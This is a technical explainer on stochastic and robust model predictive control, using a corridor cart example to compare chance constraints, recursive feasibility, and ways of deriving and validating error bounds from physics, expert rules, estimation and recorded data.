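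The usual way to enforce a whole-plan constraint is with Boole's inequality, under which the probability of at least one violation is no more than the sum of the probabilities at each step. If a 5 per cent risk is split equally over 100 steps, each step is allowed a 0.05 per cent chance of violation. The cart must then keep 3.29 standard deviations from the line, and its limit falls to 0.81, which removes nearly all the room gained from the chance constraint. Over 1,000 steps the limit would be about 0.775. Wang and Gros (2021) call this approach very conservative for long missions in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, because it ignores how violations at different times are related. If a cold night keeps a room below its temperature limit for eight hours, an hourly sum counts that one failure eight times.

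A whole-plan constraint must also cover a finite period. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, note that under mild assumptions the probability of staying safe at every step of an infinite run is zero, which helps to explain why MPC designers favour per-step constraints. A theorem in *Collective Tube Model Predictive Control With Distribution-Free Joint Safety Certificates* (2026) bounds the probability of any violation over only one planning horizon. It assumes that the controller applies the same plan's feedback throughout, whereas an MPC controller normally replaces the plan after one step.

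Designers can also bound the share of steps spent in violation over time. A bound of 5 per cent allows 50 violations in 1,000 steps, and all 50 may come in a row.

### How one push can leave no acceptable plan

Suppose the cart plans two steps ahead and every plan must end in the middle, as in the first corridor example. The cart is at 0.905 when a push of 0.12 takes it to 1.025. Two full corrections of 0.5 bring it only to 0.025, so no acceptable plan exists. Normally distributed pushes are at least this large in that direction about once in 120 steps. A longer horizon would cover this push, but no horizon covers every push, because a normal distribution has no maximum. For the same reason, no bounded terminal safe set can be invariant under such pushes. Mayne concluded in 2015 that stochastic MPC did not yet have a fully satisfactory treatment of terminal conditions.

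The shift argument can fail under chance constraints even if the pushes are bounded. Suppose the plan puts the cart's expected position in two steps at 0.908, the furthest out that the 95 per cent requirement allows for that step. The first push turns out to be 0.1 and the next correction removes half of it, so the expected position becomes 0.958 and the chance of crossing the line rises to 20 per cent. The rest of the old plan is therefore no longer acceptable. Lorenzen and colleagues explain that, in general, the probability of a violation depends on the present state and the time left, so it changes as soon as the controller measures the new state.

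When the planner finds no plan, some designers let it relax the chance constraints or minimise the probability of violating them instead. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) states that recovery mechanisms like these usually lose the strict guarantee on how often the running system breaks its limits. Other remedies keep a guarantee but give up something else.

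### Putting a bound back

One remedy is to cut off the distribution of pushes at a maximum size and plan for the worst case in all but one step. In a scheme described by Lorenzen and colleagues, only the last push before each predicted state is random, and all earlier ones take their worst values. With a cut-off at 0.1, the earlier pushes can contribute 0.05 + 0.025 + …, or up to 0.1 m, and the last one adds about 0.074 m at the 95 per cent level. The cart's limit is then about 0.826 m, less than 3 cm better than with the robust tube. Normally distributed pushes would also exceed that cut-off in 4.6 per cent of steps. A cut-off at 0.25 would leave out fewer than one push in a million, but the limit would fall to about 0.67 m.

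Lorenzen and colleagues apply the worst case only to the first step of the plan. Whatever the next push within the bound, the system must land in a state from which an acceptable plan exists and the controller can meet this same requirement again. The later steps need to meet only the chance constraints. For the cart with its two-step horizon, the next planned offset must be within 0.9 m, so that no push of up to 0.1 m takes the cart past 1 m. With a longer horizon, acceptable plans exist from further out, so the condition is looser.

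This restores recursive feasibility but weakens the fallback. The first-step constraint guarantees that the planner can find some acceptable plan at the next step, but that plan may not be the rest of the old one. If the computer crashes, the backup device has only the old plan. Lorenzen and colleagues let the designer cap the probability that the rest of the old plan becomes unacceptable. A cap of zero leads back to the stricter scheme with the worst-case pushes.

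### Planning from where the system should have been

The remaining remedies allow unbounded pushes by relying on the error-free nominal path at the centre of the tube. If no acceptable plan starts from the measured state, the controller can continue that path from its previous prediction, and the shift argument applies as before.

*Recursively feasible stochastic predictive control using an interpolating initial state constraint* (Köhler and Zeilinger, 2022) identifies a gap in several published proofs for controllers that switch between these two starting points. The proofs apply the 95 per cent guarantee from the last step at which the controller restarted from a measurement. But if the controller has not restarted since, the later measurements must have been unfavourable, so these runs are unluckier than average and the real violation rate can exceed the stated one.

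Köhler and Zeilinger repair the proof for distributions with a single central peak, if the allowance for errors is the same in both directions. For the cart, this means an allowance of 1.96 standard deviations instead of 1.645, and a limit of 0.887. In a separate example with unequal allowances, their simulated controllers did not reach the required probability.

Their own controller may start the nominal path anywhere between the old prediction and the measurement. They tested it on the cart's equation, x⁺ = x + u + w, with larger pushes and an input constraint that had to hold with a probability of at least 80.61 per cent. Over 10,000 simulated runs, it met the constraint 82.6 per cent of the time, and its cost was 82.0 per cent of that of plain linear feedback. A controller that restarted from the measurement whenever it could had a cost of 153 per cent of the same baseline. *Stochastic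 Model Predictive Control using Initial State and Variance Interpolation* (2023) interpolates the predicted spread as well as the starting point.

In the method of Hewing and colleagues, the planner always continues the nominal path from its last prediction, not from the measured state, and checks the limits only on that path. The measured state affects the planner's objective, so the plan still responds to the system's real position. Hewing and colleagues call this indirect feedback. Since no push can affect the constraints, an acceptable plan always exists if one existed at the start. The error follows the same linear equation throughout, so the designer can compute its distribution at every future step before operation begins. This works for unbounded pushes and for pushes that are related over time, such as outdoor temperatures, provided the designer knows how they are related.

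The guarantee's 95 per cent is the probability at the start. Suppose the cart's nominal path stays at 0.905 and unlucky pushes have produced an error of 0.2, so the cart is at 1.105. After the next correction, its expected position is 1.005, and it has a 54 per cent chance of still being over the line. The certificate remains correct, because errors this large are rare enough to fit within the original 5 per cent. But someone deciding at that moment whether to let the plan continue needs the 54 per cent figure. *Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances* (2026) uses measurements when they allow a plan, and bases its guarantee on the last measurement that did.

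A planner that checks only the nominal path will keep finding acceptable plans even when the model is badly wrong. Hewing and colleagues simulated a moving object whose speed had to stay within a limit with 80 per cent probability at each step, so up to 20 per cent of runs could break the limit at any one step. With a correct model, their indirect-feedback controller broke it in 8.0 per cent of runs at the worst step. When the simulated actuator was only a fifth as strong as the model assumed, the figure rose to 19.8 per cent. A controller that restarted from measurements kept it to 11.0 per cent, but its control objective, where lower is better, was about 60 per cent higher. Adding a penalty for predicted violations to the indirect-feedback controller reduced its violations to 11.3 per cent and raised its objective by 28 per cent.

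With unbounded pushes, the correction will occasionally exceed what the actuator can deliver, and the linear error equation then fails. Hewing and colleagues treat input limits as chance constraints too, and say that limits which must always hold generally require bounded pushes. Mayne notes that input limits in process control must always hold, and that the literature sometimes ignores this.

The same nominal update can support a whole-plan guarantee. *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems* (2025) proves one for the running system. It sizes the tube using conformal prediction, which turns recorded errors into limits. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) applies the shift argument to a noise-free copy of a nonlinear system, and warns that allowing too much for the noise can leave no feasible plan.

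### When nobody knows the distribution

A distributionally robust constraint must hold with the stated probability for every distribution in a stated set. A simple choice is the set of all distributions with a given mean and variance. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of an error more than k standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/k² for any distribution in this set. Setting 1/k² to 5 per cent makes k the square root of 20, or about 4.47, so the cart must allow 0.258 m for errors. Hewing and colleagues offer this calculation as an alternative to assuming that the pushes are normally distributed.

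| What the cart's plan allows for | Limit on the planned offset |
|---|---|
| Every sequence of pushes up to 0.1 m | 0.800 |
| 5 per cent per step, normal pushes | 0.905 |
| The same, with equal allowances in both directions | 0.887 |
| 5 per cent over 100 steps, normal pushes | 0.810 |
| 5 per cent per step, any distribution with the same mean and variance | 0.742 |

The last limit is stricter than the robust tube's, although it still lets the cart cross the line in one step out of 20. In return, the pushes may have any maximum size and follow a distribution of any shape. The assumed variance must still be right. If the standard deviation is 0.075 instead of 0.05, the inequality guarantees only that violations stay below 11.25 per cent. A designer can loosen the limit by considering a smaller set of distributions, such as those close to recorded data, but the set must include the true distribution.

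Guarding against many possible disturbance distributions does not by itself restore recursive feasibility. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic MPC under Disturbance-Affine Feedback Policies* (2026) describes recursive feasibility as generally unattainable when disturbances are unbounded, because arbitrarily large ones remain possible, however unlikely. For bounded disturbances, the paper ensures recursive feasibility by adding constraints to the planning problem.

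### Adjusting to the violations that occur

Shi and Jones (2025), in *Disturbance-Adaptive Model Predictive Control for Bounded Average Constraint Violations*, avoid assuming a distribution by counting violations. Their controller keeps a running number a, which it updates at each step by

a⁺ = a + η(α − v)

where α is the permitted share of steps in violation, η sets the speed of adjustment, and v is 1 if the system has just broken a limit and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.2 and η = 0.1, a violation lowers a by 0.08 and a step without one raises it by 0.02, so four good steps pay for one violation. When a is low the controller plans against a larger set of disturbances, and when a is high it plans against a smaller one.

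Adding up the updates gives a violation share of exactly α + (a(0) − a(t))/(ηt) after t steps. If a never falls below a fixed floor, the share therefore exceeds α by at most an amount that shrinks as 1/t. To keep a above the floor, the controller switches to a robust condition when a gets close to it, which requires the next state to be within the limits for every disturbance in a known bounded set. The controller also keeps the system in states from which it can meet that condition in time.

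Shi and Jones prove one version of the bound that holds only in the long run and a stricter one that holds at every moment from the start. They compared both with earlier methods in a simulation of 1,000 steps, measuring cost relative to a linear controller that ignored the limits and broke them in 49 per cent of steps. With violations permitted in 10 per cent of steps, the long-run version had 2.5 times that controller's cost and the stricter version 2.8 times. The ratio was 4.1 for a method given the exact distribution and 12.5 for robust MPC. The long-run version's share of violations reached 25 per cent at one point before settling at 10.3 per cent, while the stricter version's never exceeded 9.5 per cent. The cost advantage over the method given the distribution had almost disappeared when violations were permitted in 40 per cent of steps.

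Shi and Jones also gave the controller 30 randomly distorted models, and the average bounds held in every trial. The proof holds even if the estimate of likely disturbances is wrong, but it requires the large bounded set to contain every disturbance. For these trials, they sized this set at 1.5 times the largest errors in their calibration data. They then verified that it contained every error that occurred, which someone approving a plan in advance cannot do.

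### Failures that end the run

A guarantee that holds on average suits limits like room temperature. Shi and Jones cite a European standard that permits indoor temperatures outside the comfort range for 5 per cent of the time, which is 438 hours a year. Occupants who are cold can put on a jumper, and the controller uses the violation to correct itself.

Suppose the line in the corridor is instead the edge of a loading dock. Adjusting the controller after a violation is then too late, because the first violation sends the cart over the edge. With 5 per cent permitted, even the version of the bound that holds at every moment allows a violation at step 20, since one in 20 is 5 per cent. The proof also assumes that the controller can bring the system back within its limits, which it cannot do once the cart has fallen. Setting the permitted share of violations to zero avoids the problem, but in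 the simulation that made the controller slightly more expensive than robust MPC.

A per-step probability is not much better here, because the chance of having fallen accumulates over the run. The whole-plan probability at least measures the right event, but a 5 per cent chance of failure still means that one cart in 20 goes over the edge. The optimiser may also determine which runs fail. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) gives a delivery example in which the standard policy keeps its costs low by occasionally giving up on the delivery. If unsafe runs have lower costs than safe ones, minimising cost favours using the permitted 5 per cent. The paper notes that in some applications a violation is catastrophic and irreversible.

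A designer can use chance constraints for limits the system can cross and come back from, and a robust condition to keep the system in states it can recover from. The first-step constraints of Lorenzen and colleagues and of Shi and Jones are already close to this. Both assume a maximum disturbance, so the designer still has to state an error bound.

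## Where does the error bound come from, and can data establish it?

For the corridor cart, we assumed that no push exceeds 0.1 m per step. On a real floor, a designer has to supply that bound and can take it from physics, experience or recorded data. Each source requires its own assumption, and an approver has to judge whether that assumption is easier to check than the bound.

### Physical limits and engineering judgement

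Physics gives firm bounds when an error has a cause of limited size. The cart's steering can move it at most 0.5 m per step, so a steering command of the wrong size cannot displace it by more than that in either direction. In a robot's equations, the unknown coefficients often represent quantities an engineer can measure or look up. *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions* (Daş, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) gives damping and errors in mass or inertia as examples, and suggests taking conservative ranges from physical limits, nominal specifications or system identification, which means fitting a model to experiments. Such a range is useful only if the engineer has thought of every cause. For example, the cart's specification sheet may list its mass and the permitted wear on its wheels, but not the force from a passer-by leaning on it.

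Where physics gives no useful limit, designers can ask people who know the environment. Surma and Jamshidnejad (2024), in *State-dependent dynamic tube MPC*, propose this for search-and-rescue robots, which can be pushed off their planned paths by uneven ground. Experienced rescue staff usually express what they know in words, so the method uses a fuzzy inference system, a set of rules that turns graded descriptions such as "rough" or "fast" into numbers. The rules give a bound that varies with the robot's state, and the robot can refine them as it gathers data. The resulting tube always fits inside the usual fixed one. In simulations, the controller kept to its hard limits and found acceptable plans in more cases than ordinary tube MPC. But the rules must never understate a disturbance, and experts have seen few of the rare extremes that a bound has to cover.

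### Ruling out parameter values

Set-membership estimation starts from such a range and uses measurements to narrow it. In the example of the cart with worn wheels, a correction u moves the cart by (1 + θ)u, where θ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and outside pushes shift it by at most 0.05 m in either direction. If the cart applies a correction of 0.5 m and moves 0.52 m, the wheels alone moved it between 0.47 and 0.57 m, so θ must be at least −0.06. If the same correction next moves the cart 0.46 m, θ can be at most 0.02.

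The range from −0.06 to 0.02 is 40% as wide as the original. If the model uses the middle value, −0.02, the wheels cause an error of at most 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 m. The total error bound falls from 0.1 to 0.07 m, and the tube shrinks from 0.2 m to about 0.14 m on either side.

Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, do the same for several parameters at once. Each measurement gives a set of inequalities

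|Y − Fθ| ≤ ε

where Y is the part of the observed movement that the known terms of the model leave unexplained, F is the known factor that multiplies the parameters, and ε is the largest possible effect of disturbances and numerical error. For each parameter, the controller solves two small optimisation problems to find the lowest and highest values that satisfy every inequality so far. The true value always stays in the range, provided that it was there at the start and ε is large enough.

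If ε is too small, the method can discard the true value of θ without warning. Suppose θ is really 0.1 and pushes reach 0.08 m, but the designer allowed for only 0.05 m. A push of −0.08 m reduces the movement to 0.47 m, so the controller concludes that θ is at most 0.04. If a push of +0.08 m comes next, the cart moves 0.63 m, which requires θ to be at least 0.16. No value fits both measurements, so the designer learns that some assumption was wrong, but not which one.

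The method also needs movements large enough to reveal the parameter. With a correction of only 0.05 m, a push within the bound could account for the whole movement, so the measurement rules out no parameter value in the original range. Data from a cart that holds its position in the middle of the corridor therefore provide almost no information about its wheels.

### What happens between the measurements

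Set-membership estimation, as described here, requires an equation whose form is known. If the form is unknown too, designers can fit a function to the data with a Gaussian process. At each input x, this method gives a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near the data and grows further away. The error bound for the unknown function g is then

|g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β σ(x)

for every x at once, with a stated probability. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, use such intervals to bound the predicted path. They also impose a terminal set constraint, so that safe actions exist at every step with high probability.

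The factor β depends on a limit on how complex g can be. A simpler limit, on how quickly a push from the floor can change with offset, shows why the method needs one. Suppose the floor pushes the cart by 0.04 m at each of several offsets, 20 cm apart. If the push can change by at most 0.2 m per metre of offset, it cannot exceed 0.06 m halfway between two readings. If it can change by 1 m per metre, it could reach 0.14 m there, exceeding the cart's bound. The readings are the same in both cases, so repeating them at the same offsets would not show which limit is correct.

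Gaussian-process theory measures complexity by a norm, a single number that *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (2021) describes as showing how "well-behaved" a function is. The designer first chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly values of the function at different inputs are related. *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) defines the norm through the sum

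f₁²/λ₁ + f₂²/λ₂ + …

Here the function is a mixture of basic shapes, fᵢ is the amount of shape i, and λᵢ is the weight the kernel gives that shape. Even a small amount of a shape with a tiny weight makes the sum large.

An engineer has no simple way to measure whether a function's norm is 2 or 20. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021) demonstrates its bounds on an artificial function with a norm of 2. It sets the limit on the norm to 3, the true value plus a margin, because deriving a limit from engineering knowledge was still "ongoing work". The review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) calls the problem largely unsolved and finds it unclear how data could verify a proposed limit.

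Designers therefore often set β to a convenient constant. The resulting band looks the same on a plot as one backed by a proof. Refitting the kernel can also invalidate a previously correct limit on the norm, because the norm depends on the kernel's settings, as *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* points out.

The designer can avoid the complexity limit by assuming that g is a random draw from the Gaussian process. The stated probability is then an average over all the floors the designer considered plausible, but the cart drives on one particular floor. For robust safety guarantees, *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* recommends bounds that do not rest on this assumption, so the designer again needs a complexity limit.

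### Counting trials

A designer can also count how often errors exceed the proposed bound, without modelling the function. Suppose the cart completes 300 independent trials and no push exceeds 0.1 m. If the true breach rate were p, the chance of seeing no breaches would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5 per cent when p is 0.994 per cent, so the 95 per cent upper limit on the breach rate is about 1 per cent. That is still high for a robust certificate. If each trial is one step, a breach rate of 1 per cent gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one breach in 100 steps.

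Scenario sampling builds this kind of count into the planning problem. The planner draws a finite number of possible disturbances and accepts only a plan that meets its constraints under all of them. For convex problems, a theorem bounds the probability that a new disturbance from the same source would make the plan violate those constraints. The required number of samples grows with the number of quantities the designer fits to them. A single limit on the size of a push needs 299 samples to support the 1 per cent claim at 95 per cent confidence, whereas separate limits for pushes to the left and to the right need 473. Li (2025), in *A Risk-Aware Adaptive Robust MPC with Learned Uncertainty Quantification*, identifies the heavy computation needed to reach low violation probabilities as a key limitation.

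The samples often come from a simulator, in which case the guarantee applies only to the simulator. Suppose the simulator draws each push independently and uniformly between −0.1 and 0.1 m. With the correction −0.5e, the cart's error then exceeds 0.18 m in fewer than one step in 1,800, because successive pushes tend to cancel. A tube of 0.18 m that looks ample in simulation would be too narrow for a real slope that pushes the cart by 0.1 m at every step. Those pushes are within the same bound, but they would bring the error close to 0.2 m and hold it there.

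Conformal prediction derives a bound from recorded errors without assuming the shape of their distribution. It assumes only that past and future errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Given n recorded errors, the next one is then the largest of all n + 1 with probability 1/(n + 1), ignoring ties. The largest of 19 recorded errors is therefore a 95 per cent bound on the next error, while the largest of 18 gives a bound of just under 95 per cent.

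This 95 per cent is an average over all the sets of 19 errors that the designer might have recorded. In about 38 per cent of such sets, the largest error covers less than 95 per cent of future errors. The designer needs 59 independent errors to be 95 per cent confident that the largest one recorded covers at least 95 per cent of future errors.

| Share of future errors the bound must cover | Errors needed for conformal prediction | Errors needed for 95 per cent confidence in the recorded set |
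|---|---|---|
| 95 per cent | 19 | 59 |
| 99 per cent | 99 | 299 |
| 99.9 per cent | 999 | 2,995 |
| 99.9999 per cent | 999,999 | about 3 million |

In every row, the bound is the largest recorded error. The number of samples required does not depend on how complicated the system is, which makes the method attractive when nobody has a good model. But that number rises about tenfold with each extra nine of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, for example), and a fallback that must work at every step of a long operation needs many nines.

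### Refuting a bound and confirming it

One accurately measured push of 0.12 m refutes the claim that pushes never exceed 0.1 m, but no number of smaller pushes can prove it, because the next one may be larger. Control engineers study this asymmetry as model invalidation, which Smith and Doyle developed for robust control in 1992 and Poolla and colleagues extended to records of measurements over time in 1994. The test looks for a model error and a disturbance, both within their assumed bounds, that together could have produced the recorded data. If no such pair exists, at least one assumption is false. If one does, the data are consistent with the assumptions, but equally consistent with larger bounds.

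A failed test does not show which bound is wrong. Suppose the sensor places the cart 0.12 m from where the model predicted. A push that moved the cart 0.1 m and a sensor error of 0.02 m would explain the reading, but so would a smaller push and a larger sensor error. A designer could therefore pass the test by raising the bound on sensor error and leaving the bound on pushes unchanged. An approver who hears that a model "passed validation" should ask which bounds the designer changed after seeing the data.

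The clean record of 300 trials gives a 1 per cent limit only for the conditions in which the trials took place. If the floor was always dry, the record sets no limit for wet floors. Another 3,000 dry trials would lower the limit for dry floors to about 0.1 per cent but would still set no limit for wet ones.

### How a controller changes its own data

Conditions may differ between the trials and the operation because of the weather, but the controller alone can cause a similar difference. Suppose the floor pushes the cart outwards by 20 per cent of its offset from the middle. While recording the calibration data, a careful operator never drives more than 0.3 m from the middle, so no recorded error exceeds 0.06 m. The designer adopts 0.06 m as the bound. With the correction −0.5e, the tube then extends 0.12 m on either side, and the planner may use offsets of up to 0.88 m.

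At 0.88 m, the floor pushes the cart by 0.176 m, almost three times the bound. If the cart is exactly there, the next push takes it to 1.056 m, past the wall. The errors were recorded correctly, and there may have been thousands of them. But they were not exchangeable with later errors, because the small bound let the planner use a part of the corridor where the designer had no data.

Recording new errors under the new controller helps only if the controller then stays the same. The designer could run it 19 times, note the largest error in each run and use the largest of these as a 95 per cent bound for a twentieth run. Each run counts as one sample because successive errors within a run are usually related. But if the designer gives the planner the new bound, the plans change and the 19 runs no longer represent later ones. The designer also has to do these runs before anyone knows whether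 the controller is safe.

Statistical checks on a plan need a similar separation. In one of their methods, Naveed and colleagues test each proposed manoeuvre in simulation, and their proof requires the planner to construct the manoeuvre independently of the test samples. If the planner searched for a manoeuvre until those samples showed no failures, the failure count would no longer be valid.

### Narrowing the bound during operation

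Several recent controllers begin with a wide bound and narrow it while the system runs. Daş and colleagues do this with a safety filter, which changes another controller's commands as little as possible. At each moment, the filter uses the current parameter estimates to simulate the fallback for a fixed time. It checks, with a margin for errors in the estimates, that the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a set where the fallback can keep the system. A formula gives a maximum error for each parameter, which shrinks as informative data arrive.

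The margin depends strongly on how long the fallback takes. In the general formula of Daş and colleagues, a parameter error that disturbs the path at a constant rate d can cause a deviation of up to d(e^{LT} − 1)/L after T seconds, where L limits how fast neighbouring paths can separate. If L is 1 per second, a fallback that takes three seconds needs about 11 times the margin of one that takes one second. The margins are largest at the start, when they may leave the filter without an acceptable command. If that happens, Daş and colleagues hand control to the fallback.

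The new filter was tested on one simulated quadrotor drone, restricted to a vertical plane, with six uncertain parameters. The drone was about 59 per cent heavier than in the nominal model. A filter that used the nominal model without margins intervened too late, and the drone dropped below its minimum height. The new filter kept the drone within its limits.

The proof requires a known range for each parameter and a known equation in which the parameters appear as constant coefficients. The fallback controller must also keep the system in its final set for every parameter value in the initial range. The equation has no term for outside disturbances, so the method does not cover effects such as wind. If an outside push moves the cart 0.05 m during a correction of 0.5 m, attributing that movement to the wheels gives an error of 0.1 in θ. The calculated maximum error would still shrink, and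 the resulting range could exclude the true value.

Naveed and colleagues' method allows for a bounded disturbance and also decides when to seek informative data, an approach known as dual control. Tube MPC first provides a fallback, a path to the goal with a tube around it. The planner then proposes a detour that would reveal more about the unknown parameters. The controller accepts the detour only if a tube around it stays within the limits and ends inside the fallback's tube, and if the detour is predicted to raise the objective being minimized by no more than an allowed amount. After each manoeuvre, set-membership estimation narrows the parameter ranges.

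In simulation, a quadrotor with an unknown drag coefficient flew three obstacle courses. With the new method, it completed the first in 9.96 seconds, compared with 18.68 seconds for a controller that did not learn and 10.78 seconds for one that learned only from its ordinary flight. On the other two courses, learning only from ordinary flight was at most 0.16 seconds slower than the new method. Most of the benefit therefore came from narrowing the parameter range during ordinary flight, and the detours added little. The guarantee assumes a known disturbance bound, constant parameters, an initial parameter range that contains the true values, and perfect state measurement. The safety theorem also assumes that a feasible fallback is available each time the controller replans.

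A second version, for a simulated racing car with unknown tyre grip, replaces the tube with sampling. The controller simulates each candidate manoeuvre 1,000 times, drawing the friction coefficient uniformly from its current range. If no simulation fails, the upper limit on the failure probability is 0.713 per cent. This is higher than the 0.3 per cent a single test would give because the 5 per cent chance of statistical error is shared across up to 64 tests.

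In one set of trials, the road's true friction was 0.45 and the controller had narrowed the range to between 0.45 and 0.579. With a permitted failure probability of 1 per cent, the car stayed within its limits for the full eight seconds. At 5 per cent, the controller chose a manoeuvre that had failed in 22 of 1,000 simulations, and the car exceeded the tyre-force limit when it carried out the manoeuvre. At 10 per cent, the chosen manoeuvre had failed in 66 of 1,000 simulations, and the car again exceeded the limit. Naveed and colleagues describe these outcomes as consistent with the permitted probabilities.

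The failures may reflect more than bad luck, because friction in these trials was a fixed property of the road. If only the lowest friction values cause a failure, 22 failures in 1,000 correspond to values below about 0.453. A car on a road with a friction of 0.45 would then fail every time it tried the manoeuvre. The 5 per cent would describe the controller's uncertainty about which road it is on, but an approver could easily mistake it for how often this car will slip.

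Both methods assume constant parameters, so their ranges can only shrink. If rain reduced the friction during a race, the new value could lie outside a range that the controller had correctly narrowed on a dry track. Li's method lets the error allowance grow again. In his test, the controller used a Gaussian process every 50 steps to pick the ten disturbance scenarios that looked most dangerous, then simulated them and sized the tube to contain the resulting errors. A separate safety margin is meant to grow when the system nears or crosses its limit too often and to shrink when it does so too rarely.

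Li simulated an electrical power converter for 110,000 steps while the disturbances varied among five sizes, from half to two and a half times the baseline. His controller, which was allowed to violate the limit in 1 per cent of steps, met it in almost exactly 99 per cent of steps at every disturbance size. A competing method that also adjusted its margins during operation fell to 85 per cent at one point.

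The theory behind these results is weaker than the simulation suggests. It assumes that the Gaussian process has valid confidence intervals, which again raises the unsolved problem of the complexity limit. The proof that the ten scenarios cover new errors also has a gap. It needs to show that any uncovered scenario is more dangerous than the worst of the ten, but its inequality shows only that such a scenario is more dangerous than some fixed fraction of the worst. The printed equations also shrink the margin after a violation, which contradicts the accompanying explanation.

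The limits are also meant to be soft, so the controller can always find a plan even when no fallback exists. The safety margin grows only after the system has come close to its limit or crossed it, so if the disturbances suddenly become larger, the margin is still sized for smaller ones when the first large one arrives.

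## What happens to the fallback when the error bound is wrong?

A wrong error bound invalidates the certificate, but the fallback may still work, because the mistake doesn't change the cart's wheels or steering. Some mistakes, however, also leave the cart with no way to return to a safe state.

### Pushes larger than the bound

The corridor cart's tube certificate assumes that pushes never exceed 0.1 m, which keeps the error within 0.2 m and allows a planned position as far out as 0.8 m. Suppose the planned position stays at 0.8 m but pushes reach 0.15 m. If the cart is at the edge of its tube, at 1.0 m, the correction brings it back to 0.9 m and the next push moves it to 1.05 m. No acceptable plan exists there, because the nominal path would have to start within 0.2 m of the cart and no further out than 0.8 m. A cart that starts at its planned position leaves the corridor after two such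 pushes, the first taking it to 0.95 m and the second to 1.025 m.

If the limit is a painted line, the cart can still recover. A full correction of 0.5 m would bring it from 1.05 to 0.55 m before the next push. But the planner finds no plan because its conditions assume the old bound, so the designer must decide beforehand what the controller does in that case.

The same pushes of up to 0.15 m do no damage near the middle, because the error around a planned position of 0 stays within 0.3 m, far from either wall. In general, a cart with the correction −0.5e can hold a planned position z against steady pushes of up to (1 − |z|)/2, which is 0.1 m at 0.8, 0.25 m at 0.5 and 0.5 m in the middle. The tube certificate accepts all three positions, even though holding at 0.8 can fail if the bound is too small by any amount and holding in the middle still works if it is five times too small. An approver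 should therefore ask both whether the plan passes and how wrong the bound could be before the fallback fails.

A steady push of more than 0.5 m exceeds the strongest correction, so no position is safe. A push of 0.6 m takes a cart from the middle to the wall within ten steps.

A single oversized push is often harmless. From its planned position, the cart stays inside the tube after one push of 0.2 m. Only a cart already at the edge has no room for a push above 0.1 m. The bound can therefore be wrong for a long time without causing an accident, so an accident-free record is weak evidence that it is right.

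### Robustness that nobody designed

Nominal MPC, which plans as if the model were perfect, often tolerates errors too. Engineers call this inherent robustness. Take the first corridor controller, which had no tube and planned to reach the middle in two steps. If it minimises the sum of the squared corrections, it splits the work equally and plans −x/2 twice. It then replans after every step, so it always applies −x/2, and the real offset follows

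x⁺ = 0.5x + w

From anywhere in the corridor, a push of up to 0.5 m leaves this cart within 1 m of the middle. The controller plans as if its model were perfect and makes no allowance for pushes, yet it can handle pushes as large as any controller could. This is because of the target it was given. With a different target, the same planning could let the cart park at 0.95 m, where the first push of 0.1 m would move it past the 1 m limit.

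Rawlings (2025), in *Nonlinear model predictive control*, a set of lecture slides, describes the desired behaviour with an inequality that limits the distance from the target. One term shrinks with time and depends on the starting distance, and the other depends on the largest disturbance so far. For this cart the inequality is

|x(k)| ≤ 0.5ᵏ |x(0)| + 2 max|w|

so small pushes cause small lasting errors. Rawlings considers tolerance of small disturbances essential for any useful controller, and adds that every control system fails under large ones, giving the tsunami at the Fukushima nuclear plant as his example.

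Allan, Bates and colleagues (2016) prove a general result of this kind in *On the inherent robustness of optimal and suboptimal MPC*. It requires a continuous model and cost, and a terminal set defined by a limit on the terminal cost. The terminal controller moves every state on the edge of that set into its interior. If a small disturbance shifts the end of the old plan, one more step of the terminal controller still brings it back inside the set, so the shift argument still holds. The result covers measurement errors as well as disturbances to the state, and it holds even if the optimiser improves on the shifted plan without finding the best one.

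Two features limit the theorem's use as a certificate. It establishes that some tolerable disturbance size exists for each region of starting states, but it doesn't give that size, and an approver needs to know whether it is a centimetre or a micrometre. Allan and colleagues also replace hard limits on the state with penalties, because nobody can guarantee such limits for a system with arbitrary disturbances. Their theorem can therefore show that a cart settles near the middle, but not that it never touches the wall on the way.

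*Inherently Robust Economic Model Predictive Control Without Dissipativity* (McAllister, 2024) extends the theory to controllers that minimise an operating cost, such as energy, instead of the distance to a target. It gives conditions under which these controllers remain recursively feasible, but only for small disturbances. *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under large disturbances* (2022) notes that the usual designs ensure robust stability only for sufficiently small disturbances, even after they relax the state limits, and proposes an alternative for large ones.

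### When replanning prevents arrival

For some systems, the tolerable disturbance size is zero. Grimm, Messina and colleagues showed in *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control* (2003) that arbitrarily small disturbances can keep a system far from its target even though acceptable plans exist throughout. Their examples involve state constraints, or terminal constraints combined with a short horizon. The same group also published such examples in *Examples when nonlinear model predictive control is nonrobust* (2004).

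A system with two state variables, a and b, illustrates the short-horizon case. The target is a = b = 0, the input u lies between 0 and 1, and r is the distance from the target, √(a² + b²). The model is

a⁺ = (1 − u)a
b⁺ = ru

If a is not zero, only one two-step plan reaches the target. The controller applies u = 1, which sets a to zero and b to r, and then u = 0, which sets b to zero. From (3, 4), the system goes to (0, 5) and then to (0, 0).

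If a disturbance adds 0.001 to a after every step, the first step leads to (0.001, 5) instead of (0, 5). Since a is not zero, the only acceptable two-step plan again begins with u = 1, which leaves the system at a distance of 5. The disturbance then moves a away from zero again. The controller finds an acceptable plan at every step, but the system never gets closer to its target. A disturbance of a billionth would have the same effect.

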